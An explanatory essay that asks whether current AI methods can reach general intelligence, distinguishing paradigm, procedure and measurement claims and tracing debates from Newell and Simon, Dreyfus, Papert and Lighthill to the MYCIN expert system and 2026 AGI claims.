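# Can current AI research methods reach general intelligence? The case that AI is an empirical science without a reliable way to build minds

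## Three claims about AI research and general intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a route. Most AI systems built so far do one kind of job. General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out about as wide a range of cognitive tasks as a person can. Researchers have argued since the 1950s over whether the methods of their day could lead to a machine with that ability. In late 2026 they still disagree, although machines are now far more capable.

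The goal of building general intelligence has gone in and out of fashion. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, wrote as a frustrated insider in *Artificial Intelligence* (2006) that researchers had set out to build thinking machines, made predictions that failed, and retreated to special problems they could manage. He granted that much of this work was sound science, but complained that after half a century the field had neither a shared theory nor a shared goal.

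Sceptics often conflate three claims about this work. The paradigm claim is that perhaps no existing approach can produce general intelligence at a cost anyone could pay. The procedure claim is that the field has no reliable method for building a complex cognitive system with mental abilities specified in advance. The measurement claim is that nobody has a measure of general intelligence, so estimates of how far away it is have no firm basis. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

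### Symbols, networks and paradigms

Two broad approaches have dominated AI. In symbolic AI, programmers write the knowledge down. A program for medical diagnosis might hold the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", plus a procedure that searches for chains of rules leading from symptoms to a conclusion. A person can read the rules and correct a bad one. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, proposed that manipulating symbols is all that general intelligence requires. The other approach uses neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula that turns an input into an output, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, feed in an example, calculate how wrong the output was, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions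 the network does the task, often well, but what it has learned is spread across the weights rather than written as rules, so nobody can simply read it.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers.

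Symbolic AI and deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) are paradigms, a term that comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn used it narrowly to mean a model achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*, that gives later researchers new puzzles, ways of working on them and a standard for judging the solutions. He also used it broadly to mean everything a research community shares, including its theories, instruments, techniques and values.

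AI fits this scheme only loosely. Kuhn was describing physics, chemistry and the other natural sciences, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and he did not think the social sciences or humanities developed the same way. Wang's picture of AI in 2006 is closer to what Kuhn called a pre-paradigm period, when rival schools spend much of their effort disputing fundamentals. But one part of Kuhn's account does apply to AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that a science progresses by solving puzzles, and he refused to infer that it was getting closer to some final truth. Researchers working within an AI paradigm can likewise solve its puzzles for decades, by its own standards, without establishing whether this work leads to general intelligence.

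### What people have meant by AGI

Most people now call a machine with general intelligence an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could destabilise relations between armed states. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation.

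The term spread from a different source. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel (2011) recalled that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI. Its working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The editors had reasons to avoid "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. It implied that all other AI was "weak", and philosophers already used it for a different idea, associated with John Searle, about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel also had reservations about the new name, because he thought that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics.

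Since then the meaning of AGI has shifted in several ways, as George Musser (2026) described in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. Agüera y Arcas himself treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. On that reading AGI arrived years ago, as he and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of a new Anthropic model published by One Useful Thing in November 2026, uses a more demanding definition, under which an AGI has to match most human experts at most of the intellectual work that a person can do on a computer. The reviewer concluded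 that the model almost meets this definition.

These definitions give different answers for the same machine, and they leave out things that other people care about. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, or thinking by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, or thinking as well as we do. Defining general intelligence by the range of tasks a system can learn treats it as human-level intelligence, and leaves open how the system thinks and whether it is conscious.

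Company announcements have not made the term more precise. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) reasonably read Brockman's remark as a claim about history. Even if people later date an era from Astra's release, that would not measure what the model can do.

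### What the paradigm claim leaves open

Researchers disagree about the paradigm claim. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites five works arguing that current methods, and large language models in particular, cannot achieve AGI. It also cites an essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who think these models already have. But it is easy to overstate the claim beyond what its proponents believe.

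People can doubt today's methods without doubting that machines could think. Goertzel has expected for decades that machines will surpass people, yet he told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself with more time. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet. He expects a better machine to be more compact than a human being and to learn more from less text. A sound argument that no machine could ever think would also establish the paradigm claim, but evidence against language models does not support the wider thesis that machines can't think.

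Someone can also doubt that scaling alone will be enough without doubting current methods. Scaling means using more data, more computation and larger networks with the same basic recipe. A speaker at the World Science Festival argued that most progress of the last couple of years came from other sources, chiefly the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, show how much the harness can matter. The model was the same size in both cases, but the AGI Society reports a score of 62.7% with the test organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

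The speaker called such harnesses symbolic AI because they use loops, conditions and program interpreters. If that label is right, the leading systems of 2026 are already hybrids, and both camps could take credit for a success. So to make the paradigm claim testable, a sceptic has to say in advance which improvements would count as ordinary engineering and which as a new approach. I would count tools and memory management as ordinary engineering, but there is no agreed boundary.

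The cost condition also matters. A program that examined every possible continuation would play perfect chess, but no computer could finish the calculation. A method that works only in principle therefore does not answer the claim. Computing prices fall, so a judgment that a method is too expensive holds only for a given date.

### Bridges, drugs and building to order

Engineers calculate the load a bridge will carry before building it. Drug developers, by contrast, may have good reasons to expect a compound to work, but they have to test it on patients to find out, and most compounds that reach clinical trials fail.

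Bridge engineers have a construction procedure, which is a method for building a system with a specified ability and predicting the result before testing it. A field without one is an empirical science in the sense that it has to learn what its designs do by building and testing them. The difference is one of degree, since engineers can miss things and pharmacologists can predict a good deal about how a compound will behave before testing it. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, because its designers had not allowed for wind making the deck oscillate. The useful question about AI is therefore how much its builders can predict, and about which properties.

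Wang wanted a complete AI project to produce a theory of intelligence, a formal model based on the theory, and a computer program that implements the model. Developers of large language models mostly work in the reverse order, training a system, testing it to find out what it can do, and then looking for explanations.

AI researchers could reach general intelligence by trial and error even if the procedure claim is true. Medicine found a cure for scurvy this way. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six pairs of sailors with scurvy six different remedies, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Chemists did not isolate vitamin C until around 1930, so medicine had the cure for nearly two centuries before it had the theory. Without the theory, Lind's successors could not tell when a similar remedy would also work. In the nineteenth century the Royal Navy switched from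 lemons to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy returned on polar expeditions.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a field can have an exact procedure that is too expensive to use. Physicists turned bismuth into gold with a particle accelerator in 1980, at a cost far above the price of gold.

Mathematics also has a recent case of a result arriving before people fully understood it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, developed with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it a day later, according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The formal version runs to about 17 million lines, and the Oxford mathematician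 James Maynard remarked that no human yet fully understands it. Understanding a proof differs from understanding how to build the system that helped find it, but people can be sure that something works long before anyone can explain why.

### Measuring the distance

The same proof set off an argument about whether the machine was superintelligent. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Musk announced the arrival of superintelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that machines still cannot learn to drive in 20 hours of practice as a teenager can. One reader replied that the teenager had 17 years of training first. LeCun accepted the mathematics but disputed that it showed superintelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds the same pattern in 2023, when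 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, and people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI.

The underlying problem is what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its designers say it measures. A good written exam on traffic law may still be a poor measure of whether someone can drive. Wang explained why the problem is worse for machines than for people. Human infants start with similar capacities, so what a child can do at a given age is evidence of how well the child learns. An AI system's abilities can be completely unrelated to how well it learns, because once the test problems are fixed, an engineer can design a program that solves them and does nothing else. He proposed measuring how much and how fast a system's abilities change with experience. Researchers have since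 proposed many tests, formal definitions and numerical scores, but the AGI Society found in September 2026 that none is generally accepted.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that the claim that scaling will lead to general intelligence is not a well-formed proposition until someone specifies what "general" means and over which tasks. Forecasters handle this by picking one definition and forecasting that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews several such targets, including Holden Karnofsky's, a process that automates scientific and technological advancement. This approach seems reasonable, since a date for automated science can be a sensible estimate whatever "intelligence" means. But treating that date as an estimate for general intelligence requires a further argument that the two go together, which is again the question of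 construct validity.

Even if the measurement claim is true, it does not show that general intelligence is far away. If nobody can measure the distance, "at least a century" has no better support than "by 2030", and a forecaster has to spread the probability over both near and distant dates.

Measurement and construction are separate problems too. Lind could count recoveries without knowing what caused them. Conversely, a company might learn to build systems to order for translation, driving and bookkeeping, and know in advance how well each would perform, while people still disagreed about whether a machine that combined them was generally intelligent.

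The measurement claim is a problem for a sceptic who is certain that current methods will fail, because predicting that they will never reach general intelligence requires defining it just as much as predicting that they soon will. The sceptic can instead name one ability that any acceptable definition would include and argue that current methods cannot supply it efficiently. Bach and LeCun both do roughly this when they point to how much data machines need in order to learn. The argument only works on people who accept that the ability is required, and Agüera y Arcas, who cares about breadth, has no reason to accept that.

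## Programs as experiments and the first charge of alchemy, 1956–1976

The founders of AI also started from a single ability, problem solving, and hoped one method would cover all of it. In the summer of 1956, a small group met at Dartmouth College for the workshop that gave the field its name. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a working program, the Logic Theorist, which they had written with Cliff Shaw. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems they tried from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

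### How the programs searched

The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It searched for a statement that would imply the theorem in one step, then for a statement that would imply that one, and stopped when it reached an axiom or something it had already proved. Each step offered several choices, so the possible proofs formed a branching tree. The program decided which branches to try by using heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work.

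Newell and Simon came to believe that all problem solving works roughly like this. They explained why in October 1975, in their lecture accepting the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they wrote that stating a problem means supplying a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. A program is intelligent to the extent that its generator produces good candidates early.

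Their General Problem Solver, or GPS, followed in about 1957. It used a method called means-ends analysis, in which the program compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and applies an operation that reduces it. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with an equation of the form AX + B = CX + D. In 7X + 3 = 2X + 18, for example, the goal is an expression with X alone on the left and a number on the right.

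1. There is an unwanted 2X on the right. Subtracting 2X from both sides gives 5X + 3 = 18.
2. There is an unwanted 3 on the left. Subtracting 3 from both sides gives 5X = 15.
3. The X has an unwanted 5 in front of it. Dividing both sides by 5 gives X = 3.

A program could also solve the equation by substituting guesses until one worked. Means-ends analysis does better because, unlike guessing, it uses the facts that every permitted operation leaves the solution unchanged and that the remaining difference shows which operation to try next. When an operation did not fit the current expression, GPS first worked on the smaller problem of changing the expression so that it did. By 1959 it could solve the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank.

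GPS was general only in a limited sense. The same search method worked on logic, algebra and river crossings, but a person had to write down the possible situations and permitted operations for each. Newell and Simon acknowledged in 1975 that getting a system to set up a problem for itself was still at the frontier of research.

### The arithmetic of looking ahead

The equation is an unusually easy case because the program never has to choose between branches. If each step offers B choices, a tree D steps deep ends in B to the power of D branches, a growth known as the combinatorial explosion. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. Counting each player's turn as one move, a program has to examine about 1.5 million positions to look 4 moves ahead and about 2.3 trillion to look 8 moves ahead. At a million positions a second, the shorter search takes a second and a half and the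 longer one takes 26 days. Doubling the computer's speed barely helps, because looking one move further ahead in the same time requires a computer about 35 times as fast.

Better methods can slow this growth. From about 1958 chess programmers used a procedure called alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds one strong reply that rules out a move, it skips the remaining replies to that move. If it happens to examine the best moves first, pruning cuts the 8-move search from 2.3 trillion final positions to about 3 million. The work still grows exponentially, but the same computer can search up to twice as far ahead.

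Newell and Simon thought people get around the problem differently. Grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches, because they consider only a few moves in each position. The two men concluded that brute-force search was a much less promising way to play good chess than it had once seemed.

### A program as a question put to nature

Newell and Simon's main argument in the lecture was that computer science is an empirical discipline. They described each new program as an experiment that "poses a question to nature", with its behaviour giving clues to the answer. Unlike doctors testing a drug, researchers can read a program's code. So nobody has to build a hundred copies of a theorem prover, Newell and Simon said, to show statistically that it has failed to overcome the combinatorial explosion, because a few runs and a look at the code will expose the flaw.

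In theorem proving, for example, researchers with a background in logic wanted methods they could prove complete, meaning that the program would eventually find a proof of anything provable. But completeness puts no useful limit on how long the search takes, and the programs kept getting stuck in enormous search trees. Their builders had resisted heuristics and turned to them only after these failures.

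Newell and Simon were proud of this way of working, and Simon still defended AI as an empirical science in 1995. But this view of AI also amounts to accepting the procedure claim for their own period. Newell wrote in 1955 that the mechanisms he was suggesting for a chess program were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work. Twenty years later, he and Simon had no deep theoretical explanation of why programs did well at some tasks and badly at others. They could often explain why a program had failed, which builders of neural networks usually can't do, but only after running it.

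### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon thought that two decades of experiments supported a general law. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains expressions, built from physical patterns called symbols, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry out. Nearly every general-purpose computer fits this description.

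Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence, and "necessary" to mean that any generally intelligent system, including a person, would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. They took "general intelligent action" to have the same scope as human intelligence, within limits of speed and complexity.

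They insisted that this was an empirical hypothesis and could be false, but it is hard to think of an observation that would have refuted the sufficiency half. When a program fails, a defender can always answer that the system was too small or badly organised. A proof that human thought depends on something no computer can calculate would have refuted it, but that would be a theorem about computation and brains rather than the result of an experiment with a program. The sufficiency half also sets no limit on the resources required, so it does not settle the paradigm claim.

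The necessity half is riskier. Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which remains important even though many diseases have no germ, but a single generally intelligent system that did not work by manipulating symbols would refute the claim that symbols are necessary. It is hard to agree on what would count as such a system. A neural network simulated on an ordinary computer runs on a symbol system, so a defender could claim it as a confirmation. That defence would make the hypothesis trivial, and Newell and Simon had ruled it out by saying that they were making a specific claim about the architecture of intelligent systems, well beyond the claim that a computer can run them. On their reading, a network that showed general intelligence without any internal structures that worked as symbols would have counted against the hypothesis.

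Nobody had such a network in 1975. Newell and Simon counted the lack of specific rival theories as further evidence, but the rivals they discussed were schools of psychology. The field was twenty years old, so the lack of rivals was weak support for a claim about every possible mind.

### Dreyfus and the alchemists

Part of the evidence for the hypothesis came from psychology. Newell and Simon had asked people to think aloud while solving logic problems, and then compared the transcripts with a printout of the steps GPS took on the same problems. Ten years before the lecture, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had examined one of these comparisons in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, the research institute where Newell and Shaw had worked. Dreyfus pointed out that Newell and Simon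 themselves listed five places where GPS and the person diverged. In one of them the person went back and corrected an earlier step, and nothing in GPS corresponded to this. Newell and Simon suggested giving the program a way to look back at its past actions. Dreyfus thought this was like adding another epicycle to Ptolemy's astronomy. He was right that enough patches can protect a theory from any evidence, but a mismatch with one program doesn't show that every program would fail to match.

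His larger complaint was that early success in AI kept giving way to stagnation. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and discover and prove an important new theorem. By 1965 the chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon had written was best known for losing to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. The logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. Machine translation researchers had quickly built automatic dictionaries, but five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting good translations.

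Dreyfus thought that these failures had a common source. People, he argued, process information in three ways that programs lacked.

- **Fringe consciousness** is awareness of things without attending to them. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking each piece in turn, because the whole position makes that part of the board look interesting. Only then does the player start counting out moves.
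- **Essence/accident discrimination** is the ability to see what matters in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a planning program for logic that ignored unimportant changes to an expression. But the programmers, not the program, had decided that eight of the twelve operations were essential and four were not.
- **Ambiguity tolerance** is the ability to settle a meaning only as far as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a colleague at a nuclear test site, and it is never exact.

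He then sorted intelligent activity into four areas, according to how much each one depends on these abilities.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict on digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic | Programmable |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Programmable only to a small extent |
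| Non-formal | Ordinary language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Not programmable |

He thought researchers were wrong to treat all this as one continuum, so that success at checkers looked like progress towards conversation. He compared it to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon. The alchemists had made the same mistake. After distilling mercury from what looked like dirt, they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold, and they would have thought a critic petty for pointing out that they had produced none. People eventually made gold from other metals, but only by working on the atomic nucleus.

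Dreyfus's charge is a version of the paradigm claim, since he argued that more work of the same type would not lead to general intelligence. When researchers revived the word alchemy in 2017, their complaint was closer to the procedure claim, because deep learning worked and they could not explain why.

Dreyfus's position was also less absolute than its reputation suggests. He accepted that the brain obeys physics, so a digital computer with enough time and memory could in principle simulate it. He dismissed the idea in practice because nobody knew the equations, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take too long. Elsewhere in the same paper he argued that digital computers face a limit they cannot pass, because everyday life involves an unlimited number of possibly relevant facts and no one could put them all into a machine. This argument needs a separate answer from the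 first, which concerns only the knowledge and computing time a simulation would require.

### Papert's reply and the later chess programs

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, answered in an angry and often funny draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He separated three claims that he thought Dreyfus had conflated: that there is some limit in principle to what computers can do, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit lay only slightly beyond what programs could already do. Even if a limit existed, knowing that would not help researchers until someone could say where it was.

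Dreyfus had illustrated the limit in principle with a bet on a horse race. The result might depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that checked every possibility would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that people leave things out too, so any person will sometimes do worse than another. Dreyfus had compared the machine with a superhuman bettor who never misses anything relevant.

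Papert also answered Dreyfus's argument that a program would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle any, because each word's meaning depends on its context and the context depends on the words. By the same reasoning, Papert wrote, nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, because each unknown depends on the other, yet the solution is x = 100 and y = 1. The example shows that mutual dependence doesn't make a problem impossible for a computer, but it leaves open how much work a computer would need when thousands of meanings depend on one another. Papert agreed that such questions were deep and mostly unsolved.

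Papert argued most effectively when he used numbers. Dreyfus had put checkers and chess in different areas partly because, he said, a checkers program could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves deep. Papert gave the average number of legal moves in checkers as about 7. That makes roughly 80 quadrillion sequences of twenty moves, and a computer examining a million a second would need about 2,500 years to choose one move. The number of possibilities in checkers also grows exponentially, only more slowly than in chess, so the simple formal and complex formal areas differed in degree.

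Papert's best-known point against Dreyfus was about chess. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, and the program won easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading of his sentence, but he had also used the weakness of those programs as evidence that the boundary was near.

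Later programs moved chess out of Dreyfus's complex formal area. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University stopped trying to pick out plausible moves and had their program examine every legal move to a fixed depth. It won that year's American computer championship. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined up to 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years later than Simon had forecast.

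Deep Blue was a problem for both sides. It played chess at the highest level without anything resembling fringe consciousness, so machines may be able to do a task by a completely different method from the one people use. But it relied largely on the brute-force search that Newell and Simon had judged unpromising, and it could do nothing except play chess. Dreyfus had noticed that in every comparison made, programs without heuristics did at least as well as programs with them. He reasonably took this as a sign that heuristic programming was failing, but he did not infer that faster computers might make up for it.

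Chess provides much less evidence about the non-formal area. Papert described programs that solved algebra problems stated in English and picked out solid objects in line drawings, and these refuted some of Dreyfus's specific claims about what no machine could do. But Papert admitted that he could not produce a program that recognised family resemblances between faces, so the strongest part of Dreyfus's case remained unrefuted in 1968.

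### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Most AI researchers could ignore Dreyfus, who was an outsider, but those in Britain couldn't ignore James Lighthill because the Science Research Council had asked him for advice on whether to fund them. Lighthill was a distinguished applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, and he promised only an intelligent lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to people in the field.

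Lighthill's resulting survey, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), divided the field into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, such as programs for industrial control, and of computer models of the brain and nervous system. He thought poorly of the work meant to connect them, which included building general-purpose robots. He thought its results had disappointed even the people doing it, partly because they had underestimated the combinatorial explosion. A program could succeed in a small artificial world because there were few possibilities to search. With more facts and objects, the number of ways to combine them would grow exponentially, so success on the small problem was no evidence that the same method would handle a realistic one. Where programs did succeed, he attributed much of their success to the knowledge of the particular problem that people had built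 into them.

The council published the survey together with comments from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (1973). The psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected that the work in the middle was basic research with its own aims and that Lighthill should have judged it as such. John McCarthy of Stanford, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, made a similar complaint in his 1974 review of the survey. He thought that the main scientific business of AI was to study problem solving in itself, apart from both applications and the brain, and that Lighthill's scheme had no place for this work. He also noted that Lighthill mentioned many authors but cited none of their papers. But he conceded that the field had serious faults, including too many papers that reported a computer doing something new without explaining how the program worked or what anyone could learn from it.

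Neither reply answers the argument about growth. Researchers could fairly say that they already knew about the problem, since Newell, Shaw and Simon had described chess as a search among exponentially growing possibilities in the 1950s. Heuristics were their attempt to deal with it, but Newell and Simon admitted in 1975 that making a generator more selective usually only postpones the exponential explosion.

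A better answer is that combinatorial explosion comes from the method used to solve a problem, and another method may avoid it. Newell and Simon gave the example of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, leaving 62 squares. The question is whether 31 tiles, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover it exactly. A program that tried every arrangement would face an enormous search. But the missing corners are the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every tile covers one square of each colour, so an exact covering is impossible, and proving this requires no search.

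Lighthill's argument therefore holds against any program that has to search through the combinations, but not against one that finds the right way of looking at the problem, as people evidently do with a brain of finite size. In 1975 nobody knew how to write a program that would think of the colours by itself, so the argument was sound against the methods researchers had, though it couldn't establish a limit on later ones.

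### Limits of the methods and limits of the machine

Papert had offered a useful way to sort these objections by the kind of barrier they describe. Some barriers are absolute, because no finite machine can do the task. Others come from missing theory, a shortage of money and computing power, or a shortage of capable people. He accused Dreyfus of mistaking these other barriers for absolute ones, and he thought the main obstacles to building an intelligent machine were shortages of money and people.

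The objections about combinatorial explosion and stagnation applied to the methods of the day, and both were largely correct. Programs that searched through symbols using hand-written rules did well in small formal worlds and badly outside them. By 1975 Newell and Simon could name few programs that worked at a professional level, and they suspected that matching human experts would take very large stores of knowledge. They estimated that chess masters knew about 50,000 patterns.

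Dreyfus meant his arguments from unlimited facts and from ambiguity to apply to every digital computer, and they fail. He took one example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher. In it, a child is looking for his toy box, and "the box was in the pen". A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program would let a computer work this out. Today's language models routinely do so on digital hardware, without having been given a list of the sizes of boxes and pens.

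Their success also counts in Dreyfus's favour, because he had doubted that anyone could write down explicit rules for such things, and the developers of language models did not do so. He had quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suspected that tasks like translation might need a new type of computer that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities, and whose individual components did not carry out simple, easily described functions. That is a fair description of a neural network. Dreyfus concluded that the digital computer was the wrong machine, but his evidence was about the programs people were writing for it.

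## Knowledge engineering and the search for an experimental method, 1973–1995

By 1975 Newell and Simon suspected that a program could match human experts only if it had a very large store of knowledge. A group at Stanford University had been working on that assumption for about ten years. Its program DENDRAL worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data, relying more on detailed chemistry than on any general search method. In the early 1970s some of the same people began MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating infections. MYCIN was an expert system, a program meant to solve hard problems in one field as well as a specialist, explain its reasoning, and take in new knowledge without being rewritten.

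In *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe collected the results of the project, which they had helped to start. They called AI "largely an experimental science" and were unusually frank about the experiments that failed.

### How MYCIN reasoned

The book's opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divides an expert system into a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. One of MYCIN's rules was that if an organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus.

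The engine worked backwards from what it had to find out, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could establish an identity. The streptococcus rule required the stain, the shape and the growth pattern. If another rule could establish one of these, the engine tried that rule next. Otherwise, it asked the doctor. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. The doctor could type "why" to see the rule that had prompted a question.

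The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a rough measure of how much some evidence strengthens a conclusion. For evidence in favour, it approximates

(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and P(h|e) is the probability after it. Evidence that raises a probability from 0.2 to 0.6 closes half the gap to certainty, so its factor is 0.5. Two factors x and y in favour of the same conclusion combine to give x + y(1 − x), so 0.5 and 0.4 make 0.7. This formula treats the two pieces of evidence as independent. If they are really the same fact in two forms, the program counts it twice, and thirteen weak rules of strength 0.3 are enough to push a conclusion to 0.99.

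The builders came to think that their probabilistic justification for these numbers was flawed. The book's last chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, explains that the experts' numbers mixed how likely an infection was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. The scheme still worked, because a doctor choosing drugs for a very sick patient needs a shortlist of likely causes rather than an exact ranking.

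### Getting the rules out of the experts

Knowledge engineering is the work of turning what an expert knows into rules like these. Shortliffe, then a medical student, met regularly with two Stanford physicians, wrote down their judgments as rules, and quickly had a program running that showed them the consequences. The first rules were often too general. The physicians could correct a rule much more easily when it gave bad advice about a particular patient than when they considered it in the abstract. By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of blood infection, repairing the rules whenever a case went wrong. The knowledge base eventually reached 450 rules, plus about 1,000 facts in tables.

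The team then tested how good the advice was. In the first formal study, five Stanford specialists reviewed 15 cases and approved of just under 75% of the advice. A second study used ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, and again found about 75% approval. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book, nobody knew whether that was good, because nobody had measured how often specialists approved of each other's advice. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and there were signs that they were stricter with it than they would have been with a colleague.

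*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) fixed both problems. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

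| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 each (average 55.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| The patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but by only two ratings over the best specialist and in only ten cases. The study supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the Stanford specialists, but not that it prescribed better. MYCIN also started from a written summary, so a doctor had already examined the patient and recorded the findings. Dreyfus would have pointed out that deciding what to notice is a large part of a doctor's skill.

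### A procedure for narrow systems

The team removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the rest as a general tool called EMYCIN. By adding new rules, developers built systems that interpreted lung tests, diagnosed blood-clotting disorders and advised engineers on structural analysis.

They also learned which problems suited the method. The possible answers have to come from a fixed list, as diagnoses do. The data should be a snapshot, not a stream that keeps changing. Experts should need some time to solve the problem, but not dozens of hours, and the vocabulary has to be small enough to write down. The method is poorly suited to planning and design. Even MYCIN needed special procedures outside its ordinary rules to choose a drug combination.

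Within those limits, this was close to a construction procedure. For a specified ability, such as interpreting lung tests, builders could judge in advance whether the method was suitable, and they knew what steps to take. But they couldn't predict how good the finished system would be. The MYCIN team found that logical analysis of the knowledge base helped expose gaps, but running cases was still the best test.

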